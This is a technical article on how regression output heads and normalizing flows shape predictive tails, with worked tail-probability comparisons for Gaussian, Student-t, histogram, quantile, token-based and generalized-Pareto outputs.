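# Heavy-tailed predictive distributions and tail-risk estimation in learned models

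## Predictive distributions and the probability of large errors

A regression model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's river level or an insurer's claims next year, from a set of inputs. Many regression models output one best guess. Others output a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution over the outcome's possible values, given the inputs. This distribution gives the probability that the river will top a levee or that claims will exceed the insurer's reserves. These probabilities depend on the tail, the part of the distribution beyond a high threshold, where past observations are few or absent. A model can therefore describe ordinary outcomes very well and still misestimate the probability of a disaster by a factor of thousands.

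Actuaries have used the Pareto distribution, a power law, to model large losses since the 1920s, as Charpentier and Flachaire recount in *Pareto models for risk management* (2019). Pretrained models now output a full distribution for almost any table of data, without a statistician choosing a tail to suit the problem.

### From a best guess to a distribution

Training a model to minimise squared error yields an estimate of the conditional mean, the average outcome for given inputs, but not of the spread around it. To get a distribution, the designer chooses an output family, the set of distributions the model can express, and builds the model to output the numbers that specify one member of that family. The usual choice is the Gaussian. A neural network then outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each input x; *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) calls these mean-variance networks.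 TabPFN, a model pretrained for prediction on tables of data, instead outputs a histogram, and the similar TabICLv2 outputs a set of quantiles, as Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel describe in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

The standard training method is maximum likelihood. For each training example, take the density that the model assigns to the outcome that actually occurred. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the product of these densities as large as possible or, what comes to the same thing, to make the sum of their negative logarithms as small as possible. With a Gaussian output, each example adds this much to the loss, apart from a constant:

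½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The second term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted spread. The first term grows with the spread, so the network cannot lower its loss by widening every prediction. *Discovering uncertainty* (2025) shows that minimising this loss with a constant variance is equivalent to minimising squared error, so ordinary regression is a special case.

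If the noise is Gaussian, the true mean and variance give the lowest expected loss. Otherwise, the fitted mean and variance may still be right, but the Gaussian formula determines the rest of the predictive distribution. It gives outcomes six or more standard deviations above the mean a total probability of about one in a billion, however often they actually occur.

### Heavy tails, light tails and the shape parameter

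The survival function S(x) is the probability that the outcome exceeds x. The quantile at level p is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability p. When the outcome is a loss, risk managers call a high quantile the value-at-risk. Expected shortfall is the mean loss given that the loss exceeds this quantile. Unlike expected shortfall, value-at-risk does not reflect how large the losses beyond it are, as Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev point out in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018).

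A distribution has a heavy tail if its survival function S(x) falls more slowly than any exponential, and a light tail otherwise. The main example of a heavy tail is the power law, where S(x) is proportional to x^(−α) far from the centre. Doubling x in this region divides the survival probability by 2^α, however large x already is. For a Gaussian, each successive doubling divides the probability by a larger factor than the last.

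Statisticians summarise the heaviness of a tail with a shape parameter, ξ. For a power law, ξ = 1/α. The cleanest way to see what ξ does is through the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), which describes excesses. An exceedance is an observation above a chosen threshold, and its excess is the amount by which it is above. If excesses follow a GPD with scale σ > 0, the probability that an excess is larger than x is

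S(x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The formula covers three cases:

- If ξ > 0, the tail is a power law and has no upper limit.
- If ξ = 0, the formula becomes its own limit, e^(−x/σ), which is the exponential distribution.
- If ξ < 0, the outcome has a hard ceiling: no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ.

The cases give similar probabilities near the threshold but very different ones far above it. With σ = 1 and ξ equal to 1/3, 0 and −0.2, the probability of an excess above 1 is 0.42, 0.37 and 0.33 respectively, while the probability of an excess above 10 is 0.012, 0.000045 and exactly zero. The GPD is central because it approximates the excesses of most common distributions once the threshold is high enough, which is the usual justification for extrapolating beyond the data.

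The shape parameter also determines which moments are finite. For ξ > 0, the k-th moment (the mean of the k-th power of the outcome) is infinite whenever k is at least 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite once ξ reaches 1/2 and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1. Any finite sample still has a finite average, even when the true mean is infinite. The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed by the definition above, even though ξ = 0 and all its moments are finite.

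Expected shortfall is also sensitive to ξ, and a modest error in ξ can outweigh every other error in the estimate. Charpentier and Flachaire show that in a pure power-law tail, the mean of all losses above a level u is u/(1 − ξ). Losses above u therefore average 1.5u when ξ = 1/3 and 10u when ξ = 0.9, and at ξ = 1 the average is infinite.

### A Gaussian and a Student-t with the same variance

The Student-t distribution looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control the heaviness, and its shape parameter is ξ = 1/ν. Take ν = 3. The standard version has variance ν/(ν − 2) = 3, so dividing by √3 gives a distribution with mean zero and variance one. For positive x, its survival function then works out as

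S(x) = (1/π) · [arctan(1/x) − x/(1 + x²)]

The table sets this beside a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 | Student-t divided by Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 320 | 97 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 | 5,650 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,050 | 960,000 |

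The Gaussian and Student-t distributions assign almost the same probability to outcomes more than two standard deviations above the mean, with the Gaussian assigning slightly more. Above six standard deviations, the Student-t probability is nearly a million times larger. If the model makes one forecast a day, an outcome above six standard deviations occurs about once in 2.8 million years under the Gaussian and about once in three years under the Student-t. If each such outcome costs a billion dollars, the expected cost per day is one dollar under the Gaussian and about $950,000 under the Student-t.

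Ordinary data can help distinguish the Student-t from the Gaussian, mainly through outcomes near the mean. The Student-t puts 82% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean, against 68% for the Gaussian, and a hundred observations will usually reveal a gap of that size. Counting outcomes more than two standard deviations above the mean is much less useful, because the expected difference reaches two standard errors only after more than 13,000 observations.

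But this only helps because the Student-t ties the shape of its centre to the shape of its tail, and real distributions need not. For example, a distribution could match the Gaussian exactly up to three standard deviations and then follow a power law with ξ = 1/3, with the same 0.13% of its probability beyond that point. Its chance of exceeding six would be about 1 in 6,000, some 170,000 times the Gaussian figure. Data from below three cannot distinguish the two distributions, and a thousand observations contain, on average, only one or two from above.

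The common risk measures fall between these extremes. At the 99% level, value-at-risk is 2.33 for the Gaussian and 13% higher, at 2.62, for the Student-t. Expected shortfall is 2.67 for the Gaussian and about 50% higher, at 4.04, for the Student-t.

### How forecasters grade a distribution

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model predicts a 10% chance of flooding on each of many days, floods should occur on about 10% of those days. For a continuous outcome, the usual check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the model's cumulative probability at the observed outcome. An outcome at the predicted median has a PIT of 0.5. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

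A flat histogram is necessary for calibration but does not guarantee it, because forecasts that are too wide for some inputs can offset forecasts that are too narrow for others. The histogram is also coarse in the tails. With ten bins and a Gaussian forecast, the top bin contains every outcome more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

A scoring rule instead assigns each forecast a number, given the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. Two proper scoring rules recur throughout this subject, and for both a lower score is better. The log score is the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast assigned to the outcome, so maximum likelihood simply minimises the average log score on the training data. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predicted cumulative distribution F with a step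 function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The log score and the CRPS treat extreme outcomes very differently. If the outcome in the example above is six, the log score is 18.9 for the Gaussian and 7.7 for the Student-t, which penalizes the Gaussian heavily for assigning the event almost no probability. The CRPS is 5.44 for the Gaussian and 5.53 for the Student-t, so it ranks the Gaussian slightly better on this outcome, even though the Gaussian's probability for the event was wrong by a factor of a million.

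This is consistent with the CRPS being a proper score, since the Student-t forecast has the better expected CRPS if the data come from the Student-t. But its expected advantage is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions, and beyond six that difference is less than one in a thousand before squaring, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the centre. Landsgesell and colleagues therefore warn that forecasts with similar expected scores can have different tails. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) gives a practical example, comparing 100 wind-speed networks that had nearly identical CRPS but differed in tail calibration, which is how well they predicted the frequency and size of exceedances.

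### What exactly has the heavy tail?

People use "heavy-tailed" to describe at least three different things in this area, and an argument about one often does not apply to the others.

The most familiar case is a heavy-tailed outcome. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts forest fires with shark attacks. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few enormous fires may account for most of the area burned. A shark usually can't attack many people at once, so the worst attacks make up a small share of the total. This contrast is a claim about the events themselves and doesn't depend on any model of them.

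A model's point prediction can also have heavy-tailed errors. For one fixed input, the outcome and the error differ only by a constant, so their tails are equally heavy. Across many inputs, their tails can differ. Flood losses might be heavy-tailed while the errors of a good model are not, because the model can predict from the inputs which floods will be large. Conversely, a model that extrapolates linearly can make very large errors on extreme inputs even when the outcome is bounded.

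If some inputs are much noisier than others, errors pooled across inputs can look heavy-tailed even though the right predictive distribution for each input is Gaussian. For example, drawing from a Gaussian whose variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution produces a Student-t distribution. Before concluding that a model needs a heavier-tailed output family, one should divide each error by the standard deviation the model predicted for it and check whether the tails are still heavy.

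The remaining usage concerns how the severity of a model's failures varies across inputs, and it applies even when the model doesn't predict a number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) defines a query's risk as the probability that it draws a harmful response from a language model, and considers the probability that at least one of n queries has a risk above a threshold τ. If a share q of all queries has a risk above τ and the n queries are drawn independently, this probability is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For example, if one in 100,000 queries is above τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one such query appears among 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the same problem, using 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000.

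"Heavy tail" is a looser description here because the risks are probabilities, which cannot exceed one, so their distribution cannot have ξ > 0. The concern is that a handful of queries can account for most of the danger and that a small evaluation will miss them.

### Why catastrophic risk depends on the tail

An estimate of catastrophic risk is usually either the probability of exceeding some disastrous level or an expected loss in which such events count heavily. The probability is a tail probability by definition, but the expected loss need not depend on the tail. When tails are light and no single event can do outsized harm, total harm comes from many moderate events, so a good model of ordinary outcomes is enough.

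Heavy tails can make a large total deviation more likely to come from one extreme event than from several smaller ones. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares two ways to reach a total of six standard deviations, either two separate events of three each or one event of six. For a Gaussian, the chance that two given events both exceed three is about 1.8 in a million, roughly 1,800 times the chance that a single event exceeds six. For the Student-t from the table, the single large event is instead about 20 times as likely as the pair. A run of bad outcomes would therefore probably give some warning before ruin under the Gaussian, while under the Student-t the first very bad outcome may be ruinous.

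Estimates of extreme probabilities can also be unreliable under a light-tailed model, even when the distribution family is right, because they are very sensitive to uncertainty about the standard deviation. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) starts from a Gaussian and adds layers of uncertainty, each of which multiplies the standard deviation by 1.01 or 0.99 with equal probability. Five such layers raise the probability of exceeding three standard deviations by less than 2%, which few forecasters would notice, but make exceeding ten standard deviations seven times as likely. With layers of 10% instead of 1%, exceeding three standard deviations becomes 2.7 times as likely, and exceeding ten becomes about a trillion times as likely.

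## The tails built into common output families

The final part of a regression network, its head, turns the network's internal features into the numbers that specify a predictive distribution. Training adjusts these numbers, but the head's formula determines what they imply far from the data. Some heads fix the shape parameter ξ in advance, some estimate it, and some have no tail at all beyond a certain point. (Normalizing flows and diffusion models, which turn random noise into outcomes, have tail limits of their own.)

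### Gaussian with a learned variance

For large z, the probability that a Gaussian head gives to an outcome more than z standard deviations above the mean is close to

e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

A Gaussian predictive distribution has ξ = 0 and a light tail whatever values the network outputs. The network can only make the whole distribution wider or narrower. Maximum likelihood sets the variance σ²(x) to the average squared error at inputs like x, so every observation affects the tail, and each one counts in proportion to its squared distance from the mean.

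A few large errors can distort a Gaussian fit because the loss squares each error. If 999 errors have an average square of 1, adding a single error of 20 raises the fitted variance to 1.4 and the standard deviation by 18%, so the model overstates the spread of ordinary outcomes. The model still gives an error above 20 a probability of less than 1 in 10^63, although one training error in a thousand was that large. A Gaussian wide enough to make such errors plausible would be far too wide to describe the rest.

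More data may not help if the errors have a power-law tail. When the tail's ξ is at least 1/4, the fourth moment is infinite and the variance estimate converges more slowly than usual. When ξ is at least 1/2, the true variance is also infinite, and the fitted variance tends to keep growing with the sample size.

### Student-t

The Student-t's power law follows from its construction as a Gaussian whose unknown variance v has an inverse-gamma distribution, with density proportional to v^(−a−1) e^(−b/v) for positive constants a and b. To find the density of an error r = y − μ, average the Gaussian density over all values of v:

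p(r) ∝ ∫ v^(−1/2) e^(−r²/(2v)) · v^(−a−1) e^(−b/v) dv = ∫ v^(−a−3/2) e^(−(b + r²/2)/v) dv

Substituting u = (b + r²/2)/v moves r outside the integral and leaves p(r) ∝ (b + r²/2)^(−a−1/2). Now write ν = 2a and s² = b/a:

p(r) ∝ (1 + r²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

The Student-t density with ν degrees of freedom and scale s is proportional to |r|^(−ν−1) far from the centre, where r is the deviation from the centre. Integrating this tail gives a survival function proportional to r^(−ν), so the extreme-value shape parameter is ξ = 1/ν.

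The power law comes from the distribution of the variance. Under the inverse-gamma distribution, the probability of a variance above v is proportional to v^(−a) when v is large. An error of size r typically requires a variance of about r², and the probability of a variance that large is proportional to r^(−2a), which equals r^(−ν).

Maximum likelihood uses all the data to estimate ν, and most of the data lie near the centre. If the true ν is 3 and the scale is also unknown, the standard error of the fitted ν is about 10/√n for n observations. With 1,000 observations this is 0.32, which corresponds to 0.035 in ξ. Fitting a GPD to only the 50 most extreme errors would give a standard error of about 0.19 in ξ. The full fit is more precise because ν sets the shape of both the centre and the tail, so the other 950 observations also help estimate the tail.

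A Student-t output uses one parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, to set both the shape of the centre and the heaviness of the tails. When real errors don't link the two in this way, the fitted ν can make the tails too heavy or too light. Pooling inputs with different noise levels can lower ν and produce a power-law forecast even for a bounded outcome, while rare disasters with a separate cause may barely affect ν. An observation's pull on ν is the derivative of its log density with respect to ν. At ν = 3, moving an observation from 10 to 100 scale units from the centre only triples this pull, whereas its pull on a Gaussian's variance grows about a hundredfold. This protects the centre of the fit from outliers, but it also means the size of the worst errors has little influence on the fitted tail.

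A designer can fix ν instead of estimating it. Setting ν = 3 gives ξ = 1/3 for every input, so the network learns only μ(x) and s(x). The forecast is then fairly insensitive to errors in the scale. Overstating s by 10% raises far-tail probabilities by a third, while the same error in a Gaussian's standard deviation multiplies the predicted probability of an outcome above six standard deviations by 25.

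Alternatively, the network can output a separate ν(x) for each input, which allows the predicted distributions for some inputs to have heavier tails than others. But each estimate depends on the outcomes at similar inputs. With 100 such outcomes and a true ν of 3, the standard error is about 1. Estimating ν as 4 instead of 3 lowers the predicted probability of exceeding 2 scale units by only a sixth, but it divides the probability of exceeding 30 by 11.

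The tail also depends on whether each outcome has its own unknown variance or all outcomes share one. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2021) puts an inverse-gamma distribution with shape a on the variance of a very wide network's last-layer weights, which makes the network's outputs jointly Student-t with ν = 2a degrees of freedom. Exact Bayesian inference from n noise-free training outcomes raises the degrees of freedom to ν + n, because the shared variance becomes less uncertain with more data. After a thousand outcomes, the tail is almost Gaussian at any level of practical interest. The same prior can lead to a very different tail under another training method. If gradient descent trains only the last layer, the paper shows that the spread of predictions across random initialisations keeps the original inverse-gamma distribution, so the degrees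 of freedom stay at ν however much data there is.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture head outputs several means and variances, with a weight for each, and adds up the weighted densities:

p(y) = Σ w_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

Gaussian mixtures can describe skewed distributions and those with several peaks. Far from the centre, the component with the largest variance dominates, because its density falls most slowly. The tail is therefore still Gaussian, with ξ = 0.

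In the mixture 0.99 N(0, 1) + 0.01 N(0, 25), one outcome in a hundred comes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The probability of exceeding 6 is about 0.01 × 0.115, or 1 in 900. This is more than a million times the probability under a standard Gaussian, so the mixture looks heavy-tailed at this level. But 30 is six standard deviations even for the wide component, so the probability of exceeding it is only 0.01 × 10^(−9), or about 1 in 100 billion. Under a power law with ξ = 1/3 and the same probability of exceeding 6, the probability of exceeding 30 would be about 1 in 110,000.

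Few observations determine the width of the wide component. An outcome is more likely to have come from the wide component than from the narrow one only if it lies more than 3.6 from the mean, and about five in a thousand outcomes do. If the wide component's standard deviation is estimated as 6 instead of 5, the probability of exceeding 30 becomes 290 times as large.

A Student-t avoids this cut-off because it mixes infinitely many Gaussians, with no upper limit on their variances. Adding components to a finite mixture only moves the cut-off further out. It also makes the density more flexible, and Bergsma, Zeyl and colleagues (2023) warn in *C2FAR* that a flexible continuous density can raise its likelihood without limit by placing narrow spikes on exactly repeated values, such as counts or rounded prices. Maximum likelihood then favours the spikes regardless of how well the density fits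 the tail.

### Histogram and bar heads

A histogram head turns regression into classification by dividing the range of outcomes into bins and predicting a probability for each one. The density inside a bin is its probability divided by its width. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the version that TabPFN descends from. They trained a transformer on synthetic datasets drawn from a prior, and placed the bin edges so that each bin held an equal share of a large synthetic sample.

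If all the bars are ordinary rectangles, every outcome beyond the last edge has zero probability. Müller and colleagues prove that such a head can approximate any distribution with a well-behaved density as closely as desired, but the result does not guarantee accurate tails. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the log ratio of the two densities averaged over outcomes drawn from the head, so outcomes with zero probability under the head never enter the average. Maximum likelihood instead averages the loss over observed outcomes, and a single one beyond the last edge makes that loss infinite.

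For priors with unbounded outcomes, Müller and colleagues therefore replace the outermost bar on each side with a half-normal distribution, which is one half of a Gaussian. They scale it so that half of its probability falls inside the original bar. Since the median of a half-normal is 0.674 times its scale, this makes the scale 1.48 times the bar's width w. If the outer bar starts at e and has probability p, then

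P(Y > e + d) = 2p · Q(0.674 d/w)

where Q is the standard Gaussian survival function. The tail is again Gaussian, with ξ = 0. The network controls only p, while the width that the designers gave the bar before training controls how fast the tail falls. At ten bar widths beyond e, only about 1.5 × 10^(−11) of p remains.

*PFNs4BO* (2023) uses these networks to search for the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, and it keeps their half-normal tails. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) also attaches half-normal tails outside the range of the bins but fixes their scale at 0.5, so outcomes more than 3 units beyond the last edge together get two billionths of that tail's probability for every input and every dataset.

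Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes an output head with 5,000 bars. If those bars follow the original equal-share rule, the outermost bar on each side covers one synthetic outcome in 5,000. A user's table of a few hundred rows will rarely contain anything that extreme, so the probability the model assigns to each outer bar depends mostly on how often similar tables in the synthetic training data contained extreme outcomes.

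Quantiles can be limited to a finite range even when the density is not. The TabPFN package includes a bar distribution with full support, according to Prior Labs' *bar_distribution* reference page. But according to Prior Labs' *predictive distribution* page, the package computes quantiles by inverting a piecewise-uniform cumulative distribution within the grid of bars. Even the 99.9999% quantile therefore cannot lie beyond the grid's last edge, although a density with half-normal ends continues past it.

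### Quantile heads

A quantile head outputs the predicted quantiles q at a fixed list of levels, such as 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Training usually minimises the pinball loss, which for level p is

- p(y − q) if the outcome y is above q
- (1 − p)(q − y) if it is below.

The slope of this loss depends on which side of q the outcome falls, but not on how far from q it is. The expected loss is lowest when a share p of outcomes falls below q. Multiplying the largest outcome in the training data by a thousand therefore leaves the best-fitting quantiles unchanged if that outcome was already above all of them.

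Because of this robustness, a quantile head does not specify the distribution above its highest level. If that level is 0.99, the forecast puts 1% of outcomes above the predicted quantile q but does not specify whether they exceed it by 1% or by a factor of a million. The forecast therefore determines neither the mean nor the expected shortfall at the 99% level. Adding higher levels helps only if there are enough data to estimate them, and 1,000 observations contain on average only one outcome above the 99.9% quantile.

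Software that needs a complete distribution but has only quantiles must fill in the rest with some rule, such as joining the quantiles with straight lines. Bergsma and colleagues point out that a forecaster using linear splines for its quantile function has a piecewise-uniform density over a finite range, so it treats the outcome as bounded.

Implicit quantile networks take the quantile level p as an extra input, so a user can request any level. If training draws p uniformly between 0 and 1, only one draw in 10,000 is above 0.9999, so the network's output there is mostly extrapolation. A network that is continuous in p also has a finite output at p = 1, which caps the outcomes it can predict, unless the designer first transforms p so that 1 maps to infinity. Neural extreme quantile regression instead fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to outcomes above a moderately high quantile.

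### Numbers written as tokens

A language model can predict a number by writing it out. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) study heads that produce a number one token at a time, so that its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In their simplest scheme, the designer rescales all outcomes to lie between 0 and 1, and the head writes the first few digits. Three decimal digits give 1,000 bins, but the network only has to choose among ten options at each step. Like an ordinary histogram, the resulting distribution puts no probability outside its range. Their theorem on its accuracy also covers only densities on the interval from 0 to 1.

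A second scheme handles outcomes of very different sizes by writing each number as a sign, an exponent and a few leading digits. *Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict quantities such as a program's memory use. The number 72.5 becomes a plus sign, an exponent of −1 and the digits 725, which means 725 × 10^(−1). With one digit for the exponent, the largest possible number is 999 × 10^9, just under a trillion, and anything larger has a probability of zero. Below this ceiling, the output layer normally gives every permitted token at least a tiny probability.

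The size of the error from a wrong token depends on the token's position. Changing the last digit can turn 72.5 into 72.9, while changing the exponent from −1 to +9 turns 72.5 into 725 billion. If the model gives 725 billion a probability of one in a million, that value adds 725,000 to the predicted mean.

Such stray probabilities may come from imperfect training rather than the data. Song and Bahri note that a model can produce huge outliers even when the true distribution is bounded. In their experiments with this scheme, averaging more samples sometimes made predictions worse, because a larger set was more likely to include an outlier. The tail can be very heavy up to the ceiling. If the stray probability is spread equally across exponents, the amount above a threshold falls by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in the threshold, whereas under a power law it would fall by a constant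 factor.

One remedy is to train the head to output each number several times, then take a majority vote at each position. Song and Bahri found that this greatly reduced the error, although too many repetitions could make the task harder to learn. They measured the squared error of point predictions, so their result does not show whether voting preserves the probabilities of genuine extremes.

Lowering the sampling temperature does not preserve the tails, because it concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares each token's probability and rescales. If two possible exponents have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the rarer one falls to about 0.01%, whether it was a model error or a real possibility. Song and Bahri found that a temperature of about 1 generally matched the true distribution best.

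### A flexible centre with generalized Pareto tails

A spliced head uses one distribution for the centre and another for each tail. Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet (2021), in *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-Tailed Time Series*, combine a histogram with two GPDs. At each time step, a network reads the past values of the series and builds the forecast for the next value as follows:

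1. The designer divides a range of outcomes into n bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin.
2. The designer chooses a tail share q, such as 5%. The upper threshold u is the level that the binned distribution exceeds with probability q, and the lower threshold is its mirror image.
3. Beyond each threshold, a GPD replaces the bins. The network outputs a shape ξ and a scale σ for each of the two GPDs, which makes n + 4 outputs in all.
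4. Each GPD receives a weight of q, so that the total probability remains one. For any level y above u, the forecast is P(Y > y) = q(1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).
5. Training adjusts all n + 4 outputs together to maximise the log probability of the observed values under the binned and GPD parts.

The bins make the centre robust because training them is a classification problem, so an extreme value does not distort them as it distorts a Gaussian's variance. The GPDs supply tails that can follow a power law, and the heaviness of these tails can change over time and differ between the upper and lower sides. The thresholds move with the forecast, so a value that is extreme in a quiet period may count as ordinary in a turbulent one.

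The tail still depends on a small share of the data. With q = 5%, only about 50 of every 1,000 observations inform each GPD, and the network has to learn from them how ξ and σ vary over time. If u = 2 and σ = 1, the probability of exceeding 3 is about 2% whether ξ is 0.2 or 1/3, but the probability of exceeding 30 is 1 in 250,000 when ξ is 0.2 and 1 in 22,000 when ξ is 1/3.

A large q can bias the tail estimate by including ordinary outcomes, while a small q leaves too few observations to fit. Ehrlich and colleagues argue that moving thresholds ease this problem, but the user still has to choose q.

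Bergsma and colleagues attach the tails differently. Their C2FAR head first chooses among coarse bins, then among finer bins inside the chosen one, and it leaves the outermost bins open-ended. Inside the upper open bin, which starts at a fixed edge b, outcomes follow a Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y) = p(b/y)^α

Here p is the predicted probability of reaching the open bin, and ξ = 1/α. The network outputs both p and α, so the data determine how much probability the tail holds, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues fix this share at q.

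Only outcomes beyond b provide information about α. If α is the same for all inputs, its maximum-likelihood estimate is one divided by the average of log(y/b) over those outcomes. If the grid is wide enough to contain all the training data, there are no outcomes from which to estimate α. The network still outputs a value for α, but that value reflects its random initial weights and whatever else it learned.

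### One agreed quantile, many tails

Suppose several heads each predict an outcome centred on zero and assign a 1% probability to values above 3. The table shows the probability each head assigns to values above 30.

| Head | Probability of exceeding 30 | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | less than 1 in 10^119 | the formula |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 1 in 85,000 | the formula and ν |
| Mixture of N(0, 1) with 3.2% N(0, 25) | 1 in 32 billion | the widest component |
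| Bars with half-normal ends, outer bar from 3 to 4 | less than 1 in 10^75 | the bar's width |
| Bars with half-normal ends, outer bar from 3 to 13 | 1 in 1,500 | the bar's width |
| Quantiles up to the 99% level | undefined | the software's rule for filling the gap |
| Number tokens | anything from 0 to 1% | the exponent tokens |
| GPD above 3, σ = 1, ξ = 0.2 | 1 in 1.1 million | the estimate of ξ |
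| GPD above 3, σ = 1, ξ = 1/3 | 1 in 100,000 | the estimate of ξ |

The Gaussian and the Student-t with fixed ν extrapolate using an assumed value of the tail shape parameter ξ. That value may be badly wrong, but anyone who knows the family and ν can work out ξ and judge whether it suits floods or insurance claims. A GPD tail outputs ξ explicitly, so a user can inspect it and compare it with other evidence.

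Output heads that use bars, quantiles or tokens fit the centre of the distribution with fewer assumptions, but their tails depend on details that designers often choose for other reasons. The two bar heads in the table could assign identical probabilities to every outcome below 3, where 99% of the data lie, and still differ by more than 70 orders of magnitude in the probability of exceeding 30, because one bar has a different width.

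Users rarely have a chance to notice such details. Prior Labs' documentation lists detecting heavy tails among the uses of TabPFN's full distribution, but the quantiles TabPFN returns by default run only from 10% to 90%. The quantile benchmark in the TabPFN-3 report covers the same range. *FIRE* (Yu, Sung and Ahmed, 2026), a method for combining fast and slow simulations, passes TabPFN's mean, variance and default quantiles to a second model. As long as each outer bar holds less than 10% of the probability, replacing its half-normal end with a power law would not change any of these quantiles.

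## Heavy tails in normalizing flows and diffusion models

Normalizing flows and diffusion models use a network to transform random noise, nearly always Gaussian, into an outcome, rather than to output the parameters of a named distribution. The tail of the predictive distribution therefore depends on the tail of the noise and on how far the network stretches the largest noise values.

### From noise to a distribution

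A normalizing flow is an invertible map T, which the designer builds by stacking simple layers whose parameters come from neural networks. To sample an outcome, draw z from a standard Gaussian and compute y = T(z). In a regression model the networks also take the inputs, so each input gets its own map. For a single outcome and an increasing T, the density is

p(y) = φ(T⁻¹(y)) / T′(T⁻¹(y))

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Where the map is steep, it spreads the noise thinly and the density is low. Maximum likelihood training runs the map backwards, from observed outcomes to noise, and adjusts the networks to raise this density.

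To build a diffusion model, the designer adds Gaussian noise to the training outcomes in small steps and trains a network to estimate the score, the slope of the log density of the noisy outcomes. Sampling starts from Gaussian noise and uses the estimated score to remove it step by step.

Flow matching replaces these steps with a smooth path. It mixes each outcome Y₀ with Gaussian noise Y₁ to form Y_t = (1 − t)Y₀ + tY₁. A network v(y, t) learns the average velocity Y₁ − Y₀ of the paths that pass through y at time t. A solver then generates a sample by starting from noise at t = 1 and integrating dy/dt = v(y, t) back to t = 0.

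### Why a Lipschitz map keeps a light tail light

A Lipschitz function stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) that if a random variable Z is light-tailed and a function T is Lipschitz, then T(Z) is also light-tailed.

The Gaussian case takes a few lines. Since T moves no point more than L|z| away from T(0),

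|T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L|z|

The outcome can exceed y in size only if |Z| exceeds (y − |T(0)|)/L. A standard Gaussian exceeds r in size with probability at most e^(−r²/2), so for any y above |T(0)|

P(|T(Z)| > y) ≤ exp(−(y − |T(0)|)² / (2L²))

The bound falls as fast as the tail of a Gaussian with standard deviation L, so T(Z) cannot have a power-law tail. With several noise dimensions, |Z| is the length of a vector and the bound gains only a polynomial factor. For other light-tailed noise, the same inequality gives E[e^(λ|T(Z)|)] ≤ e^(λ|T(0)|) · E[e^(λL|Z|)]. The right side is finite for a small enough λ > 0, so T(Z) cannot be heavy-tailed, because the exponential moment of a heavy-tailed variable is infinite for every λ > 0.

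The proof needs only the linear bound on |T(z)|, so it also covers maps that grow at most linearly but are not Lipschitz everywhere. The same bound implies that if the noise has a power-law tail with shape parameter ξ, the outcome's shape parameter is at most ξ.

### Which models the theorem covers

Many flows, including Real-NVP, MAF and Glow, use affine layers, in which coordinate j of the output is σ_j z_j + μ_j and networks compute σ_j and μ_j from the other coordinates. Jaini and colleagues show that such a layer keeps light tails light if σ_j has an upper bound and μ_j is Lipschitz. The usual implementations meet both conditions, and they bound the scale with a function such as a sigmoid. Stacking more layers does not make the tails heavy, because a composition of maps that each grow at most linearly also grows at most linearly.

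The theorem does not cover some flows, but these may still fail to produce power-law tails. If a layer computes y₂ = z₂e^(z₁), then log|y₂| has a Gaussian-type upper tail, so y₂ has a lognormal-type tail, which is heavy but has ξ = 0. Jaini and colleagues found that unbounded exponential scales made training unstable on heavy-tailed data. A cubic map of a Gaussian has a tail of about e^(−y^(2/3)/2), which is also heavy with ξ = 0.

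To test the theorem, Jaini and colleagues trained Real-NVP on 5,000 draws from a two-dimensional Student-t with ν = 2. They estimated a shape parameter of 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for both the trained flow and its Gaussian noise. These estimates are rough, since the true values are 0.5 for the target and 0 for the noise. Still, the flow's tail matched that of its noise rather than its training data, as the theorem implies.

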